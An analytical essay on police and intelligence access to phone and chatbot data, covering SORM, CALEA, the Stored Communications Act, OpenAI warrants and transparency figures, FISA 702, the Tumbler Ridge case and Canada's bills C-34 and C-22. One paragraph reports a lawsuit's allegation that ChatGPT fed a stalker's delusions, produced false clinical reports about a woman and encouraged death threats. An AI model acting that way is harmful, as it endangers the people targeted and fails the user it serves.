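Almost every case here became public because something unusual happened. Text messages failed in Athens, an acquaintance tipped off Evdokimov, and Kirsanov emigrated with an archive. WikiLeaks published an earlier set of 209 documents from the Russian contractor Peter-Service, according to IBTimes UK's *WikiLeaks releases 'Spy Files: Russia'*. None of the Russian cases came from an official inspection. More careful eavesdroppers in Athens might have gone on listening for years. The known cases therefore prove that these failures happen, but they aren't enough to estimate how often.

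They are also a poor guide to which country's system is safer. No known Russian failure matches the scale of Salt Typhoon, but American failures can become public in many more ways. Even in America, disclosure can be slow. In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, and the agency withheld it for four years. It came out in November 2026 only because the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had sued for it, according to EPIC's *Politico* page. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. It is hard to know whether he is right, because the hackers did not get in through SS7, one of the weaknesses in the report. A Russian campaign group that suspected a similar warning about SORM existed would have much less chance of obtaining it.

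Secrecy hides successes too. Kirsanov recalled that his colleagues felt their software helped catch murderers and terrorists, and they may have been right. Zakharov writes that no official statement has ever credited SORM with solving a major crime. An agency might well keep quiet about its best results to protect its methods, so this silence is not evidence that SORM is useless. But Russia's Supreme Court already releases the number of interception requests, and a yearly count of convictions that relied on intercepted calls would tell criminals little more.

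## How does access work when the authorities must go through the provider?

American phone companies, like Russian ones, must build wiretapping capability into their networks, but one of their own employees has to switch a wiretap on. Section 105 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) allows interception inside a carrier's switching premises only with a court order or other lawful authorisation, and with the "affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier".

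Suppose a detective in Ohio wants to hear a suspected drug dealer's calls. A judge signs an order, the detective sends it to the phone company, and an employee there checks it and enters the suspect's number. Federal Communications Commission regulations require the company to record the number, the starting time, the officer who presented the order and the employee responsible. Russia's Order no. 70 banned logging this kind of information.

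The detective then listens from a police building, much as an FSB officer would. Section 103, also in the U.S. Code, requires carriers to be able to deliver intercepted calls to a place outside their premises while protecting the privacy of communications the police are not authorised to intercept.

"Other lawful authorisation" covers some emergencies, in which a senior American official can approve a wiretap and then apply to a judge within 48 hours. Russian officers can also listen for up to 48 hours without a judge's approval. But the American carrier still gets a written certification, which it can keep on file and use to check who authorised the wiretap.

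CALEA requires companies to build in the capability to wiretap, and the Salt Typhoon hackers showed how attractive such systems are to intruders. But the act exempts "information services", which almost certainly include chatbots, so no American law currently requires an AI company to build wiretapping equipment. The exemption also means that Section 105 doesn't protect chatbot users, who depend instead on the company's control of its own servers and on a different statute, which governs stored data.

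### The European handover interface

European operators keep their side separate from the police side and connect the two through a standard "handover interface". The European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which writes technical standards for the industry, divides this interface into three channels. The police use the first to order the operator to start or stop an interception. The operator uses the second to send metadata and the third to send content.

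The police therefore have no direct control over the exchange. When they ask for an interception, the operator's administration system sets it up, and the exchange copies one customer's communications to the police. If the order covers only metadata, the operator can leave the content channel unused. Under SORM, the officer decides whether to collect content.

The separation depends on how the operator handles each order. The standard allows paper or electronic orders, and an operator could program its system to carry out every electronic order automatically. The operator would still have its own record of each order, but it could no longer stop a bad one in time.

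### What the police need to get a chatbot user's data

The police usually want a chatbot user's past conversations, which the company stores. The main American law on stored data is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which requires stronger justification for more revealing data.

The Ohio detective can use a subpoena to find out who owns an account. A subpoena is a formal demand, which a prosecutor or an agency can often issue without a judge's approval, and it can produce the user's name, address, payment details and login times. For other records about the account, the detective can get a court order by giving a judge specific facts that show the records are relevant to the investigation. For the prompts and replies, he needs a warrant, and must show probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime.

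The act was written for email and computer storage, so lawyers have had to work out whether it applies to chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it clearly does. Courts have accepted for more than 20 years that what passes between a person and a website is an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as content. A chatbot's reply is content too because, like a search query, it reveals what the conversation was about.

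Privacy lawyers on a 2026 conference panel, summarised in the law firm Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, broadly agreed, but they thought the act's outdated definitions might lead a court to decide otherwise. Neither source covers the memories and safety flags that an AI company may attach to an account. The act defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and a memory such as "has breast cancer" seems to fit that definition. A flag for self-harm also reveals what the user discussed, though the police could call it a business record and ask for it with a court order.

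OpenAI's policy on these demands took effect on 1 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). Officers submit each demand through an online portal. The demand must name the officer, identify the account unambiguously, describe the data and specify the period. OpenAI discloses content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, and supplies only the data the demand covers. Pfefferkorn found the policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, less clear because it requires "appropriate legal process" and gives a subpoena as one example.

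OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone. The user can then ask a court to block the demand, and so can OpenAI. If the user is later charged with a crime, the defence can argue that the search was unconstitutional and ask the judge to exclude the evidence. The Stored Communications Act itself doesn't provide for excluding it.

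In an emergency, the police can ask OpenAI for data without any order. OpenAI may disclose it if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. The officer must explain the danger and why there isn't time to get a warrant. The company may refuse, but it has to decide in place of a judge, with only the officer's account to go on. In 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to hackers who forged emergency requests. Hackers can't use this method under SORM, because officers don't send requests to the provider.

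An agency that is still preparing its application can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data. OpenAI will keep the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. No judge needs to approve this, but the agency receives none of the data until it produces a subpoena, order or warrant.

For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary requires Irish authorities to have an order authorised by a judge before it discloses any user data, except in an emergency. Unlike American police, Irish police therefore need a judge's authorisation even to find out who owns an account.

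### Does the Constitution protect a conversation with a chatbot?

Congress can amend a statute, so it matters whether the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, would require a warrant anyway. The main argument that it would not is the "third-party doctrine", under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as a bank. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) quotes Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, who expects the police may argue that users have no privacy in their chats because AI companies train models on those chats.

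The Supreme Court has been narrowing the doctrine. In 2018 it held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days or more of a person's location records from a phone company. It went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned only a few hours of location data, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Google had supplied the data in response to a geofence warrant, which covers every phone that was in a certain area at a certain time.

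Neither case was about chatbots, but Diggs's predicted argument looks weaker after them. The court protected location records even though phone companies also use them for their own business, and a chat history usually reveals more than a few hours of movements. But a court could treat chats differently because people choose to type a prompt, while a phone sends its location automatically.

The Supreme Court majority left lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant itself was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. That question is the more pressing one for AI companies, because police have already used a prompt to find an unknown person.

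### The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

In October 2025 a federal court in Maine unsealed a search warrant addressed to OpenAI. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data*, called it the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Agents of Homeland Security Investigations had spent about a year trying to identify the administrator of a dark-web site for child sexual abuse material. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and described some prompts and the replies.

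The agents didn't know the person's name or account, but they now had text that only one account was likely to contain. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how they then used a warrant to ask OpenAI to find the account behind those exchanges and supply its owner's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet, and the agents arrested a suspect.

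A "reverse warrant" lets investigators start with a piece of evidence, such as a search query, and ask the company who is connected with it, whereas they normally start with a suspect and look for evidence. Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited because it relied on distinctive prompts and long replies that were very unlikely to match anyone else's. A warrant for everyone who had searched for a certain street address might identify an arsonist, but also people who looked it up to attend a party or deliver a pizza.

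OpenAI's rule that a demand must identify the account unambiguously should exclude such broad searches, but a company can change its policy or interpret it loosely. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, which suggests how quickly demand can grow. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them.

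An American AI company can still delete conversations early or store them in a form that it cannot search by prompt. Russian operators don't have this option, because the law specifies both what they store and how the FSB reaches it. EFF, an American digital rights group, wants AI companies to commit publicly to resisting bulk surveillance orders. That would help, but deleting the data early is safer than promising to defend it.

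The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, in a case where agents already knew whose account they wanted. Pfefferkorn takes both cases as signs that federal agencies accept that they need a warrant. Two cases are weak evidence of a general policy, as she partly concedes, since the agent in Maine may simply have reused the wording of an ordinary email warrant.

### How many requests AI companies receive

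AI companies receive few requests from the authorities relative to their number of users, but the total is rising fast. The latest figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page cover January to June 2026. The newest report listed by Anthropic (2026), the maker of the chatbot Claude, covers the second half of 2025. In the table, the numbers in brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data.

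| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

The total number of requests to OpenAI rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months. Even so, the company received less than one request for content a day in 2026, so a lawyer could read every one. Google counts requests for accounts across its services, so its totals are a poor guide to how often authorities seek chatbot conversations.

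In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83 per cent of content requests, 65 per cent of non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. The others were not necessarily all refused on principle, since some may have named an account that didn't exist and agencies may have withdrawn others. The emergency figure is still striking, because officers who asked without a court order usually received no data.

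The figures also leave out conversations that the police read on a suspect's own phone. Anthropic encourages agencies to go to the customer first where possible. This works better when the customer is a business that can answer through its own lawyers than when it is a suspect who might delete the evidence.

About four in five of the requests OpenAI received in 2026 were for non-content data, which the police can often get without a judge's approval. Russian law is stricter on paper, since it requires a judge's decision even for call records, which an American prosecutor can get with a subpoena. But the subpoena goes to the provider, which can read it, count it and object to it.

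### Gag orders

A judge can forbid a provider from telling a user about a warrant, subpoena or court order if there is reason to believe this would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. These reasons are often good. The suspect in Maine, for example, would probably have wiped his computers if OpenAI had notified him first.

A gag order stops the person with the best reason to object from doing so. Only the provider can then challenge the demand, and it may know nothing about the case. The law sets no maximum length, so an order can last as long as the judge considers appropriate. When Microsoft sued the Justice Department in 2016, it said that courts had issued nearly 2,600 gag orders against it in eighteen months, and that more than two-thirds had no end date. The following year, the department told prosecutors to limit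 most orders to one year, and Microsoft dropped the case.

OpenAI promises to notify users once a gag order expires. Neither its reports on government requests nor Anthropic's include the number of gag orders, so outsiders can't calculate how many users learned of a request in time to fight it. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would challenge a demand on behalf of a user who doesn't know about it, and whether it has ever tried to have a gag order lifted. No such challenge is publicly known.

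The FBI can also use national security letters, which demand limited information about a user's identity without a judge's approval. The FBI can itself order the company to keep a letter secret, although the company may ask a court to review that order. American law restricts what companies can publish about these letters and other national security demands. OpenAI reported receiving between 0 and 249 such demands in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 in all of 2024. Both ranges include zero, so they don't show whether either company received any.

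### Secret directives under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without a warrant for each person. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general procedures for up to a year. The agencies then choose the targets themselves and send the provider a directive to help. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the privacy community anoni.net.

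The programme grew out of surveillance that bypassed the court. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts that the Bush administration collected communications in bulk outside FISA after the attacks of September 2001. Phone companies cooperated. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, later made public documents about a locked room in San Francisco to which the company sent copies of internet traffic for the National Security Agency. AT&T knew about the surveillance and didn't stop it, but because the company was involved, Klein saw the wiring and could tell a court about it.

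A company that receives a Section 702 directive knows which accounts it must supply, and can challenge the directive before the special court. No judge rules on each person targeted, so the company has no such ruling to check. It must also keep the directive secret from its customers.

Section 702's definition of a provider covers electronic communication services and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. FISA takes these terms from the laws that govern stored data, so if Pfefferkorn is right that the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for chatbot conversations, the definition probably covers AI companies too. The intelligence agencies could then use Section 702 to obtain foreign users' conversations, even though the same argument protects American users from the police.

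emptywheel's *FISC Rules That Redacted Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023), a blog post on a court victory by an unnamed company, shows one limit. The appeals court held that the definition applies to each service separately. An AI company might thus have to supply chats from its website but have no obligation concerning a model that customers download and run on their own computers. In 2024 Congress widened the definition to include any service provider with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. A chatbot company's servers fit that description easily. No public ruling has applied it to one.

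Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but the surveillance continues. Existing directives remain valid until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and a provider that disobeys a court order to comply can be held in contempt. The court reportedly gave its last annual approval in March 2026, and the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the agencies will generally need an order from the court for each target.

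Some members of Congress want to renew the law before then by adding it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to renew it before the new Congress meets because he expects that Congress to pass a very different version. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) presents a letter in which the campaign group and 26 others oppose the plan. Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November.

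The main dispute is about what happens after the provider has handed over the data. A foreigner's messages include those that Americans sent him, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's name without a warrant. It made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The provider isn't involved in these searches and never learns of them, so at this stage it knows no more than a Russian operator does. Requiring a warrant would put a judge back in the process for Americans but would not protect foreigners, such as a student in Jakarta whose chatbot history an agency had collected.

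The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That is a strong argument for keeping some form of the programme. But the figure covers everything the agencies collect under it, so it doesn't show that searches for Americans need to remain warrantless.

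### Direct access outside Russia

Phone companies have provided much of the evidence that direct access exists in other countries. In June 2014 Vodafone published a report on government demands in 29 countries where it operated. It said that in a small number of them, the law gave agencies their own permanent link to its network, so they sent it no demands for interception. Vodafone didn't name those countries, but it called on governments to end the practice.

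Millicom, which runs mobile networks in Latin America, has reported that the authorities in Colombia have direct access to its network, and that it could face penalties if they found that it had learned about interceptions in their system. Russia's technical rules are not known to include such penalties.

These disclosures also show that transparency reports can mislead. A company may report zero demands because a country does little surveillance or because its agencies take data directly. In 2021 the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, defined direct access as mandatory, unmediated government access to data and called for more openness about it. Even when companies can't count how often direct access is used, they can say whether it exists, if the law allows them to.

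Sweden shows that a state can remove the provider's control over access without giving full control to the intelligence agency. Operators that carry internet traffic across the Swedish border must deliver it to special connection points, but they don't learn what the agency is looking for. A separate inspectorate then gives the signals intelligence agency access only to the cables that a court has approved, as the European Court of Human Rights described in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021).

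The European court still found a violation, partly because Swedish law didn't require the agency to consider people's privacy before sharing material with foreign services, and partly because people who complained never received a reasoned answer. The inspectorate also gives access to whole cables rather than individual accounts, so it can't check each name the agency searches for.

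## What would proposed laws require AI companies to report or build?

The police can ask an AI company for data only once they know of a crime or suspect someone. Sometimes the company notices a dangerous user first and has to decide whether to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia over possible "furtherance of violent activities" but did not contact the police. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police allege that the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, then took her own life.

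Canada's parliament is considering two bills that affect AI companies. Bill C-34, which the government introduced after the shooting, covers what AI companies should report. Bill C-22 revises an older plan for police access to data and covers what companies may have to build.

### How OpenAI decided not to call the police

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. They closed the account but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral at the time.

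This was a high threshold, because someone can be dangerous without typing out a plan. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user who seems to pose a risk of imminent violence even if the conversation doesn't mention a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had closed in June 2025.

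She dated the work on these criteria to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have adopted them before the shooting. If so, it could have applied them to accounts it had already closed and might have found this one. It is not publicly known whether anyone tried.

Closing the account did not stop the user from using ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for recognising people who come back after a ban missed her second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it. When a company bans a user without a referral to the police, the user may therefore carry on under an account the company hasn't linked to them, while the police know nothing.

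OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to periodically review the thresholds of its automated system. Those thresholds matter as much as the criteria for calling the police, because they determine which conversations a reviewer reads.

### What is established and what is alleged

OpenAI has confirmed that the account was flagged and banned, and that the company decided not to refer it. OpenAI told a local radio station that it had considered a referral, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*.

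How worried OpenAI's staff were is less certain. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on company sources, that the chats described gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. Nobody can judge how close the case was to the threshold without reading the chats, though a long debate would suggest it was close. Provincial officials have also questioned why OpenAI did not mention the chats at a meeting the day after the shooting.

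Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised, and the company faces lawsuits over the shooting. OpenAI failed to report the user, but it is much harder to prove that a report would have prevented the shooting. Eight months before the attack, police would have had to pick the report out from other tips, find the user and have legal grounds to act. They might have done so, but OpenAI's apology is not evidence that they would have.

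Another lawsuit, in California, concerns a man accused of stalking his former girlfriend. According to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. It also alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, generated false clinical reports about the woman and encouraged him to send her death threats. The judge's order to keep his account blocked does not establish that these allegations are true.

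After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia demanded a uniform reporting threshold for AI companies. This addresses a weakness, because OpenAI chose its 2025 threshold and later changed it without needing anyone's approval, and a competitor could choose a different one. Under a common rule, companies would report the same threat whichever chatbot received it, provided they noticed it.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a research centre at McGill University, argues that requiring companies to monitor and report private conversations is not enough. It warns of conflicts with privacy and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and also wants rules on how companies design their chatbots. Bill C-34 mostly takes this design-based approach.

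### What Bill C-34 requires of chatbot companies

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media, chatbots and some other online services. *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, describes the bill as among the first Canadian statutes to impose safety duties directly on chatbot companies.

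At first reading, Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) covers publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship. A general assistant like ChatGPT can do that even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion. The rules would apply only to chatbots above a certain number of users, though the government could add a smaller one that posed a significant risk. The government has yet to set that number, so the law firm Torys (2026) considers the bill's full scope unclear.

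Suppose a man in Calgary tells a chatbot that he is going to kill his former boss. Section 51 requires the company to have measures that immediately interrupt the conversation and direct him to a crisis service where he can talk to a person right away. The same applies if he says he wants to kill or harm himself. The section doesn't require the company to warn the boss or the police, and the man can close the window without contacting the crisis service.

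Critics object that a chatbot cannot interrupt such conversations without checking all the others. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article in the Epoch Times, argues that companies will have to monitor everything. Under the bill, companies need not search proactively for seven listed types of harmful content. Those types do not include every intention a user might express, so the exemption probably doesn't remove the need to check each message.

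The article is therefore right about the checking, but a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it. It could recognise a threat and interrupt the conversation without any employee reading it. The greater risk to privacy is what the company stores afterwards. Section 25 requires companies to keep all records needed to determine whether they are complying, which could include a record of each interruption. The police could then seek a warrant for a list of the users whose conversations were interrupted.

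### What the bill says about calling the police

Under Section 17, the commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what information it should send and how. The guidelines will cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's in 2025 because it doesn't require a plan or an imminent attack. The commission could still advise companies to report only some of the cases that meet the threshold.

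Before issuing the guidelines, the commission must consult the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner. If it rejects a recommendation from the Privacy Commissioner, it must explain why.

Companies do not have to follow the guidelines. Section 58 requires each company to submit a "digital safety plan" describing the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police. The bill therefore does not require companies to report users, and a company with no process for deciding when to do so could truthfully say that in its plan.

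The plan must also state how many times the company notified the police, which agencies it contacted and under what circumstances. The company must publish the plan, but without the circumstances or anything else that could prejudice an investigation. It may also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information, and some companies may use this exemption to keep parts of their criteria private.

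A reader might therefore learn that a company had contacted the RCMP 200 times in a year, but not what the users had written or whether any of them was dangerous. Researchers accredited by the commission could not get these details from the company either, and the commission could not include them in its own reports. The ban has no time limit. There are good reasons to keep a live investigation secret, but the ban would still apply after the police had concluded that a user was harmless.

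The bill neither requires nor clearly forbids a chatbot company to tell a user that it has reported him. But it bars social media companies from mentioning a police report when they notify users about flagged content.

The commission may see some conversations itself. Its inspectors can, without a warrant, require anyone to supply information they consider necessary for checking compliance. They need a warrant or the occupant's consent to enter a place, which under the bill includes accessing it remotely. The bill has a rule for keeping chats confidential, which suggests the drafters expected some to reach the commission. That rule applies only if the company has agreed with the user to keep the conversation confidential, and the commission can override it in the public interest.

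### Penalties and a possible route to a duty to report

A company that breaks the act can face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever is greater. For certain offences, such as disobeying or misleading the commission, the maximum fine rises to C$20 million or 5 per cent. For a company with global revenue of C$20 billion, the two limits would be C$600 million and C$1 billion.

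Neither penalty applies to a company merely for ignoring the guidelines on calling the police, even if it admits that it never makes referrals. It could face the larger fine if it falsely told the commission that it referred every credible threat. The guidelines would probably still influence companies, because after another shooting, the victims' lawyers would compare what the company did with what the commission had recommended. A company that fears such a lawsuit has a reason to report doubtful cases too.

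Section 52 might allow the commission to go further. It requires chatbot companies to take any measures that the commission's regulations prescribe for "situations" in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone. Notifying the police is arguably such a measure, and the bill does not expressly exclude it. The commission would not need to consult the Privacy Commissioner before making these regulations, although it must do so for the guidelines.

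A court would probably reject that reading. The bill deals with police notification separately, in guidelines, and requires a minister to review the act within three years of its taking effect. The report on that review must recommend whether to make notification compulsory. Requiring that recommendation would make little sense if the commission could already make notification compulsory by regulation. A one-sentence amendment to Section 52 could remove the doubt.

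The bill may still change. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended it before a House of Commons committee in late November. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the committee will probably turn to amendments in the new year, and the government's majority lets Miller decide which ones succeed. The main disputes have been about barring under-16s from social media and defining online hate. The rules on contacting the police have attracted less attention, though they may affect chatbot users more than either of those issues.

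### Reporting rules outside Canada

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act allows but does not require companies to warn the police about a danger to life. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires companies to file annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. The reports must state how many times the company directed users to crisis services and must not identify users.

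EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model for American legislators, would instead bar companies from giving the police access to chats without a proper warrant and let people sue over privacy violations. The warrant requirement would protect the user whose dark short story alarmed a reviewer. But without an exception for emergencies, it would also prevent the referral that OpenAI says it would now make in the Tumbler Ridge case.

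Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act may already cover some chatbots. It requires hosting services, which store information at a user's request, to inform the authorities if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Storing a user's chat history seems to fit that definition, but it is less clear whether a chatbot as a whole does. The act also rules out any general obligation to monitor users, so companies do not have to search for evidence of such crimes.

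The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. If someone used a model to make a pathogen and people fell ill, the developer might have to report it. But the duty covers harm connected with the model, so it does not require the developer to report a user who has only asked suspicious questions about biology.

Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for services where people share or search for content. According to the regulator, Ofcom, a chatbot falls under the act if it meets the definition of one of those services or publishes pornography. In 2024 Ofcom suggested that the act also covers content from user-created chatbots. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, doubts this, because the relevant duties cover content that other users may encounter. A private conversation with a chatbot would usually fall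 outside those duties.

China has the broadest rule of these. Article 14 of its 2023 measures on generative AI requires a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities to act against that user, for example with a warning or a suspension. The provider must also keep records and report to the authorities. The rule applies even when no one's life is in danger, and Chinese law prohibits some political speech.

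| Rule | What triggers a report | Must the company report? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy in June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning of violence | No, it was OpenAI's own policy |
| OpenAI's later policy | Potential risk of imminent violence, even without a target, method and time | No, it is OpenAI's own policy |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person | No, the commission would issue guidelines |
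| EU Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Yes, if the chatbot is a hosting service |
| China's 2023 measures | Use of the service for illegal activities | Yes |

These triggers cover biological misuse more fully than cyber misuse. A user who seemed to be preparing a biological attack could meet all of them, although meeting OpenAI's would depend on how soon the attack seemed likely. Someone using a chatbot to steal bank passwords would normally meet only the Chinese one, because the others depend on violence or danger to people. A law meant to catch hackers would need a different threshold and would have to distinguish them from the many security professionals who ask similar questions.

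### Canada's lawful-access bill

A company can comply with all these reporting rules without building any means of access for the police. But Canada's Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, which the government introduced on 12 March 2026, would require companies to develop and maintain the technical capability to supply data that the police and the intelligence service are legally authorised to have, according to a Government of Canada briefing (2026). The bill's second part contains the Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act, a revised version of Part 15 of the government's earlier Bill C-2, according to the law firm Fasken (2026).

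Under the bill, Cabinet could make regulations requiring "core" providers to build interception capabilities and keep metadata for up to six months. The public safety minister could also issue an order to any electronic service provider, core or not. In *Bill C-22*, Song and Graham (2026) find no overt limits on what such an order could contain, although the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, would have to approve it.

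The proposed rules would probably cover AI companies. Bill C-2 defined an electronic service as one that creates, stores, processes or transmits information by technological means, which describes a chatbot well. It is not yet clear whether cabinet would treat any AI company as a core provider, but the minister could issue an order to one without waiting for that decision, because orders can also go to providers outside the core group.

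The bill also leaves details of the equipment to regulations and orders. An AI company might have to build a tool for quickly finding one user's conversations, and Parliament may never vote on whether the company's employees or an agency's officers would operate it. If the officers operated it, the arrangement would be much closer to SORM.

As first proposed in Bill C-2, the act also prohibited a provider from revealing that it had received a ministerial order or what the order contained. If the final law keeps this rule, an AI company's customers may not learn that it has built such a tool, though the Intelligence Commissioner would know.

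The first part of the House of Commons' *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026) governs how the police obtain data. If they had reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, they could require a telecommunications company to confirm, without a judge's order, whether it serves a particular person. They would need a judge's order to get a subscriber's details. That order could go to anyone who provides services to the public, which presumably includes AI companies. A House of Commons committee amended this power in June so that the order covers subscriber information that the judge specifies.

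Many AI companies are based abroad, where Canadian orders have been difficult to enforce. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order for data held by the French hosting company OVH, reasoning that it had a "virtual presence" in Canada. OVH has appealed. Bill C-22 would create a clearer procedure for seeking subscriber information and metadata from foreign companies.

The House of Commons passed the bill on 18 June, the same day the committee reported its amendments. The Senate began studying the bill in September and passed it on 3 December by 58 votes to 6. ABlawg (2026), a Canadian legal blog, calls the bill long overdue but notes objections over privacy, encryption and its breadth.

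The Senate's most important change would require cabinet and the minister to be satisfied that each obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that the committee added this requirement over the objections of the bill's sponsor and police witnesses. The committee also tightened the definition of a "systemic vulnerability", a type of security weakness that the bill does not require companies to introduce. But it rejected a proposal to limit the retention rule to metadata companies already collect, and a 6–6 tie prevented it from returning to the subject.

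The retention rule would remove one way AI companies can protect their users. A company could still delete prompts early, because the rule concerns metadata. But it might have to keep records of when and where each person logged in, including records it would otherwise never have created.

On the last day of debate, senators also rejected an amendment that would have stopped the government from using the act to make companies decrypt data or weaken encryption. Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that Senator Tony Dean opposed it as both unnecessary and a threat to police powers. When another senator asked whether it could be both, Dean replied, "I obviously believe it can." Both objections could be right only if the amendment had effects beyond encryption, and Dean did not identify any in his answer.

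Another senator, Pierre Dalphond, defended the decryption clause because it follows America's CALEA. Geist answers that CALEA excludes messaging services, while the Canadian bill covers them. The messaging service Signal has told committees of both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service. Encryption matters less for chatbot companies, which normally store conversations in readable form. The retention rule and orders to build search tools pose a greater risk to chatbot users.

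The bill has returned to the House of Commons, which must decide whether to accept the Senate's changes. The government supports eight of the committee's 11 amendments but opposes the requirement that obligations be necessary and proportionate. Geist suggests the government should explain which unnecessary or disproportionate obligations it wants to impose. Courts already apply similar tests to many government decisions, which would weaken any objection that this one would invite lawsuits over every technical rule.

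### Britain's capability notices and the Apple case

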